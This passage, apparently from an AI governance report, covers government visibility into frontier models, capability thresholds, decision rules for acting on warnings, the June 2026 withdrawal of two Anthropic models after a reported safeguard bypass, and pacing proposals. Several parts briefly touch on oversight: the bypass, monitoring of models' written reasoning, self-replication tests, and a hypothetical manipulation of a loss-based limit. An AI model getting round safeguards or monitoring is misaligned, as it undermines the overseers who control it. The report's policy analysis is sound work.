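| Channel | What governments learn | How often | Who measures, and with what access | When a jump would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Scores on dangerous tasks and the strength of safeguards | Around major releases, with occasional reports on trends | AISI and CAISI, using models that companies share | Within weeks of getting access |
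| Reporting laws | Large training runs, incidents and companies' risk assessments | By event or model, and quarterly in California | Companies, using their own records | In the next summary, at release or after an incident |
| White House Accord | Whether companies have teams, auditors and controls | No regular schedule | Company staff and auditors, with access that each company arranges | Only if a company or auditor discloses it |
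| Foresight and expert reviews | Scenarios and a summary of research | About once a year, with some updates | Outside experts, using mostly published evidence | Months later |

The channels work best together. A company might report in a quarterly summary that its researchers rely heavily on an unreleased model, and a testing institute could then ask for access to it. No law makes this follow-up automatic. California's summaries go to a state emergency office, while the federal testers work under separate agreements.

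### What governments still cannot see

#### Unreleased models

Companies' most capable models are often unreleased. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) cites a September 2026 paper in which Bengio and others warn that systems that automate AI research will first be used inside companies, where outsiders may not see them. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. Governments could learn from the manuscripts that the model existed and was good at mathematics, but could learn little about its other abilities.

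Most rules still depend on a model's release. China's final 2023 rules exempted unreleased systems, which the draft had included. The American framework offers up to 30 days of access before release, which helps only if a company plans to release the model. If a company uses a model internally for five months before inviting testers, the government will learn at least five months late how much the model speeds up research.

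Companies already share some unfinished models with governments. AISI received two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and CAISI's agreements allow tests before release. Companies also have good reasons to restrict access, since every additional copy or account makes theft easier. That risk is a reason to test models securely on the company's own computers, but neither it nor the existing sharing is a reason to make officials wait for a release date.

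#### Countries without access

Most governments have neither jurisdiction over a leading AI developer nor a testing agreement with one. Bello argues that Canada and the EU should use their summit in Montreal to demand visibility together. Leaders of 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian proposal for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". As Bello points out, states would first need to agree on the thresholds and be able to tell when a model crosses one.

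Open-weight models are a partial substitute for closed ones, because any government can download and test them. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The best open-weight models therefore trailed the closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

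A government that tested only open-weight models would see roughly the capabilities that closed models had several months earlier. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, closed models would by then handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The difference would be larger after a jump like the one in April 2026.

Independent tests can also disagree. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and concluded that none could. Governments that rely on different laboratories could receive opposite conclusions about the same model.

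Testing institutes are trying to reduce both problems by working together. Their international network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common methods, and AISI has made agreements with Australia and Germany. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they do not give a country the right to test a foreign company's model.

#### Too few testers

Public testing bodies are small for the work they have to do. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. In the United States, Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to rebuild its expertise immediately.

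Testing work accumulates quickly. If five companies each released a major model every two months and gave testers 30 days with each one, the testers would have to complete 30 evaluations a year, usually with two or three under way at once. Each evaluation would cover several subjects, and some models would need further tests after an update. METR's review of Anthropic alone took 11 weeks.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, says agreements with more companies help the centre "scale our work in the public interest". AISI uses software to reduce routine work. One tool stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, and another helps staff find the important parts of an AI agent's work. Specialists still have to design harder tasks, and AISI's current cyber tasks are already too easy for the best models.

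#### Compute as a weakening proxy

Reporting laws cover companies and models based on training compute. Developers can estimate compute before a model exists, and the figure is harder to dispute than a test score. But the link between compute and capability is weakening.

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, as Faisal reported. California's law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above that threshold. But the incident reports it requires concern frontier models, which it defines by the same threshold, so an incident involving a smaller but highly capable model might not count. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and would include many of the models that fall below California's.

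Better methods will weaken both thresholds. Patel and Han found that, for small models, the compute needed for a given score fell 1.9-fold a year. If the same rate held for frontier models, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.8 × 10²⁵ in two years and less than the European threshold in just over three and a half. The rate for frontier models could be quite different.

Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses when it runs. AISI found that raising the limit on that computing power changes how capable models appear and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. Two models with the same training compute could therefore pose very different risks.

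Under European law, the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the compute threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt. Officials can then use compute to decide which models to examine first. The Commission still has to find out that a smaller model is unusually capable, which again raises the problem of access.

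Thresholds based on capability would be more direct, but companies currently write their own. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered any model that could significantly help certain groups make and use them. According to Bello, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met this definition "under a very literal reading". Anthropic said the model did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture, and it rewrote the threshold in May. The change may have made the definition more accurate, but a government that had tied its response to the old wording would have had to decide whether to still treat the model as a warning.

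## Deciding what to do with a warning

A warning such as the one from Anthropic's old weapons threshold is easier to act on if officials have agreed in advance which result triggers which response.

### What a threshold needs

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or government has said it will act. To work as a trigger, it needs a measure, a level, a safety margin, someone who decides whether a model has crossed it, and an agreed response.

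The safety margin depends on how long the response takes. Suppose a government concludes that models become a serious danger to power networks at a time horizon of 40 hours on cyber tasks, and that the networks need six months to prepare. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it grows 2.4-fold in six months, so the warning level should be about 17 hours. If the true horizon could be twice the estimate, the warning level should be about 8 hours. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not reliably check the 17-hour level with its current tests.

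Companies' own safety thresholds are often incomplete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR review of twelve published safety policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Companies have set the thresholds with little justification and often check them with private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed one.

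A company with a weaker trigger can also put pressure on its competitors to relax theirs. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. Enforcing the minimum would require an oversight body with the power to audit companies.

### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule for choosing the level is to act when

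p × L > C

- *p* is the probability of the event.
- *L* is the loss that acting would avoid.
- *C* is the cost of acting, which officials pay whether or not the event would have happened.

If acting costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 20 in a disaster, it is worthwhile when the probability of the disaster is above 1/20, or 5%. The avoided loss is usually smaller than the total damage. If a disaster would cost 100 and acting would prevent a fifth of that, the avoided loss is 20.

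A warning should change a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. In the earlier example of a trend test with a 38% false positive rate, an alarm raised the estimated probability that the pace had doubled from 10% to 21%. If the threshold is 5%, officials should have acted before the alarm, when the probability was 10%. If acting costs 3, the threshold is 15%, and the alarm justifies acting. If it costs 5, the threshold is 25%, and the alarm is not enough.

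Officials can also wait for better evidence. Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of being real, and acting now costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20 if it is. The average net benefit of acting now is 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. If officials wait until they know whether the threat is real, they bear the cost only if it is, but they may act too late to avoid the whole loss. If they could still avoid 8, the average net benefit of waiting is 0.1 × (8 − 1) = 0.7, so they should act now. If they could still avoid 15, it is 1.4, so they should wait. The two options are equal if officials who wait could still avoid a loss of 11.

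The rule cannot settle disagreements about the probability. In METR's survey on a threefold acceleration, experts' median estimate for each of four extreme events was above 18%, while superforecasters' was below 0.5%. With a threshold of 5%, the two groups would give opposite advice.

### Compute, capability or the pace of progress

The table compares five possible bases for a threshold.

| Basis | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
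|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The EU's 10²⁵ operations | Developers can estimate it before training | Better methods achieve the same ability with less compute |
| Capability | OpenAI's cyber thresholds | Concerns what a model can do | Depends on good tests and clear wording |
| Expected harm | Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | Can account for who has access to a model | Depends on very uncertain estimates |
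| Rate of progress | Anterola and colleagues' rule for AI research | Can detect an acceleration from any cause | Misses steady progress towards a dangerous level |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's "common limits" | Available before a model is released | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws largely assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, while companies were turning to reasoning models. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, but his objection to compute thresholds still applies because a model's ability depends on both pretraining and reasoning.

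#### Capability and expected harm

Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would cause, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a possible risk without setting a threshold, and dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

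To put such thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm is $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The method then multiplies the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. With a factor of 0.2, this model would add $25 million.

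The estimates behind such a calculation are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate global damage from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 0.2% increase would add $1 billion, which is the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk in California's law, though the law counts damage from a single incident. The uncertainty about current damage is hundreds of times larger than the increase a regulator would want to detect. The researchers found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

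#### The pace of AI research

AI that automates AI research could lead to harm in more than one way, so Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for it on the pace of progress. An auditor would measure progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They find that this rule already covers the wording of all three companies' thresholds.

Whether a rule triggers a response would depend on the measure it uses. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, but the public capability indices show no break. A rule based on loss would therefore have triggered a response this year, but one based on an index would not have. Trend tests also raise many false alarms, so a break in one series is a better reason to investigate than to stop development.

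#### Common limits on loss

Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of a suitable milestone, which is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

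At the pace of earlier years, a company whose model has a loss of 0.76 would need almost three years to reach 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. At the pace of 2026, it would need about five months, so developers would have very little time to agree on a limit.

Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any limit than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared test text, but Pachocki's article does not name one.

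They are more worried about manipulation. A developer could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z, which would give it an infinite loss on any test text containing a Z. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training.

A limit on loss would also only partly slow progress. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models improved on Epoch AI's index at 52% of the usual pace when the loss of their base models stayed the same (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behaved the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if a limit led companies to put more effort into other kinds of training.

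Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they could not use. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could rise very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because it would gain time and could lead to a broader agreement. They would prefer a version that also restricted research on new pretraining methods.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

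In June 2026 the American government acted on a warning within about a day (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

1. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
2. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.
3. On Friday 12 June, about 24 hours after these events began, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.
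4. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone.
5. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit against the order.
6. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

The public still does not know the technical details of the flaw or whether an independent party has confirmed it. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. It is also unclear whether the company had a fair chance to respond.

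The legal basis was uncertain too. The government cited export-control law, which can treat giving a foreign person access to technology as an export. But when a foreign user sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, as an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review* pointed out.

The order also came three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models, so some people might see the order as retaliation. Rasser's criticism applies either way, because even a valid warning needs a process for checking it and choosing a proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence.

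Acting before the evidence is complete can be reasonable if a flaw could cause great harm within days. But the government could have kept the first restriction short and required an independent test before extending it. That would have reduced the damage from a false alarm without delaying the initial response.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The second case began with a joint statement on 5 December, in which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update would not remove them unless it changed that mathematics.

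Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the American government about the encryption flaws their models had found, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies announced that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), published a separate notice the same day. Three days later, the companies confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings.

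The official response is to replace vulnerable systems sooner. The government had already approved standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics without the same weaknesses and should resist attacks by future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to switch their critical systems earlier.

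Outsiders cannot judge how quickly the authorities acted because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. A week between the first report and the public warning would be quick, but several months would be harder to defend.

The public messages were also confusing. The three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's own notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if attackers cannot yet use the weaknesses but could eventually use them to read important secrets. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) says the joint statement strongly suggests that no cryptographic disaster is imminent.

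Neither company has named an affected algorithm or published its methods. This makes it harder for attackers to repeat the discoveries, but it also keeps most users from knowing whether they are exposed. Bitcoin owners, for example, cannot tell from the statement whether the mathematics behind their transactions is affected. The Rupture Brief objects that two companies and the officials they consult now control knowledge about where the internet's cryptography fails.

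Secrecy did less damage here than in June because users can act without knowing the details. Many organisations would have had to adopt the new standards eventually, so acting on the warning mainly adds the cost of adopting them sooner. By the cost rule, even a fairly small chance of an attack can justify this expense.

The case also shows the value of testing unreleased models. If the companies had looked for these abilities only after release, users might have found the weaknesses before defenders had any warning. But the government learned of them because the companies chose to report them. A discovery that has caused no harm may not count as an incident under the reporting laws.

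### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the American government clearer powers to act on such warnings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

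| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main form of control | Government safety standards for models | Government approval before each release | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards |
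| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Yes | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original version on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version would have required independent audits and transparency reports. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

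Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before companies use them internally, so the government would not have to wait for a release. The Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people.

Its most unusual provision would let CAISI, the government's testing body, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit inputs to development, such as computing power, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

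Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capability growth. Suppose CAISI allowed a company's score on a capability index to rise 14 points a year, or 7 points in six months. The 90% interval for a leading model's score on Epoch AI's index is about 6 points wide, so after six months CAISI could not reliably distinguish a company that had gained 7 points from one that had gained 10.

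The bill's biggest problem is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. At AISI's latest rate, the time horizon for cyber tasks would grow 14-fold over those 18 months. During that time, officials could halt development in an emergency but would have few milder options, much as in June.

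Some delay is unavoidable because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards. Discussing another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It adds that with only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Congress could shorten the delay by funding the hiring now and imposing simple duties, such as providing access to internal models, before the full standards are ready.

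In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups said that any federal law should, at a minimum, include binding safety standards set by the government, require independent audits and not weaken state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the first demand.

### Proposals to pace development

Blocking a dangerous model does not stop a company from building a stronger one. Proposals to pace development would limit how quickly new capabilities appear. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four options for the US government, from the simplest to the most demanding.

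- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their best models, including internal ones.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** A company might have to use 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. Only 5% would remain for everything else.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could automate research only with models that had finished training at least, for example, nine months earlier.
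- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a limit.

They recommend starting with the simpler options and using either the second or the third, but not both. The government would use a capability index to check whether the shares of compute were working and adjust them if necessary. The fourth option is their ideal, but it depends most on subjective estimates. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which would allow a total risk of about 11% over a year.

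Limits on compute need a definition of the work they restrict. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They argue that companies will otherwise relabel research to avoid the limit. Their rule would produce more false alarms about individual projects and could slow useful research that is hard to classify.

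Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes risk assessments, audits and evaluators with the same access as employees, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

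If each model takes four months to build and depends on help from the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The effect would be smaller if researchers made good progress with the older model in the meantime. The wait would also give evaluators time to examine the new model before it influenced its successor.

### False alarms and late action

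In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency argues for acting early. Officials had warning signs before the attacks of September 11, the Challenger explosion, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Fukushima meltdown, but nobody combined them in time or acted on them. The article proposes a council of AI companies and security officials that would meet weekly and report to one senior White House official with the authority to order tests or an emergency response.

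The historical examples are all warnings that came true. To know how often early action is useful, one would need to count similar warnings that proved false. The proposal is inexpensive, though, and would not require a new agency or law. Naming one accountable official would also help prevent the problem Ansoff described, in which a signal reaches an organisation but never affects its decisions.

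Responding in graduated steps reduces the harm from false alarms. The table applies the cost rule to three responses, using invented costs and benefits. Each response replaces the one above it.

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided | Worth choosing over the previous response above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model more often | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Test it and restrict its riskiest uses | 1 | 14 | 10% |
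| Withdraw it | 4 | 20 | 50% |

An official who could only withdraw the model or do nothing would withdraw it at any probability above 20%. At 25%, however, withdrawal has an average benefit of 0.25 × 20 − 4 = 1, while restricting the riskiest uses has a benefit of 2.5. The middle option prevents an unnecessarily harsh response and makes officials less likely to do nothing when the probability is between 10% and 20%. Graduated steps work badly if the danger grows faster than officials can escalate, so officials still need the power to stop a model immediately.

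Critics worry that AI companies would gain too much influence over any new regulator. In October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company can therefore support regulation in general while trying to weaken its terms.

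Rasser replies that this kind of influence can occur without an agency. In June, one company's unconfirmed claim led the government to shut down another company's products. An agency with published procedures and its own technical staff would at least make such claims easier to check. Its independence would still depend on who funded it, who appointed its leaders and whether its staff expected to work for the companies later.

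Others fear that limits would make the United States lose its lead over China. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, so a six-month American pause could eliminate most of the lead if foreign developers kept improving at the same pace on their own.

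The cryptography case supports both sides of this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others may soon do so. A lead helps defenders only if they use the extra time to replace vulnerable systems before foreign models catch up.
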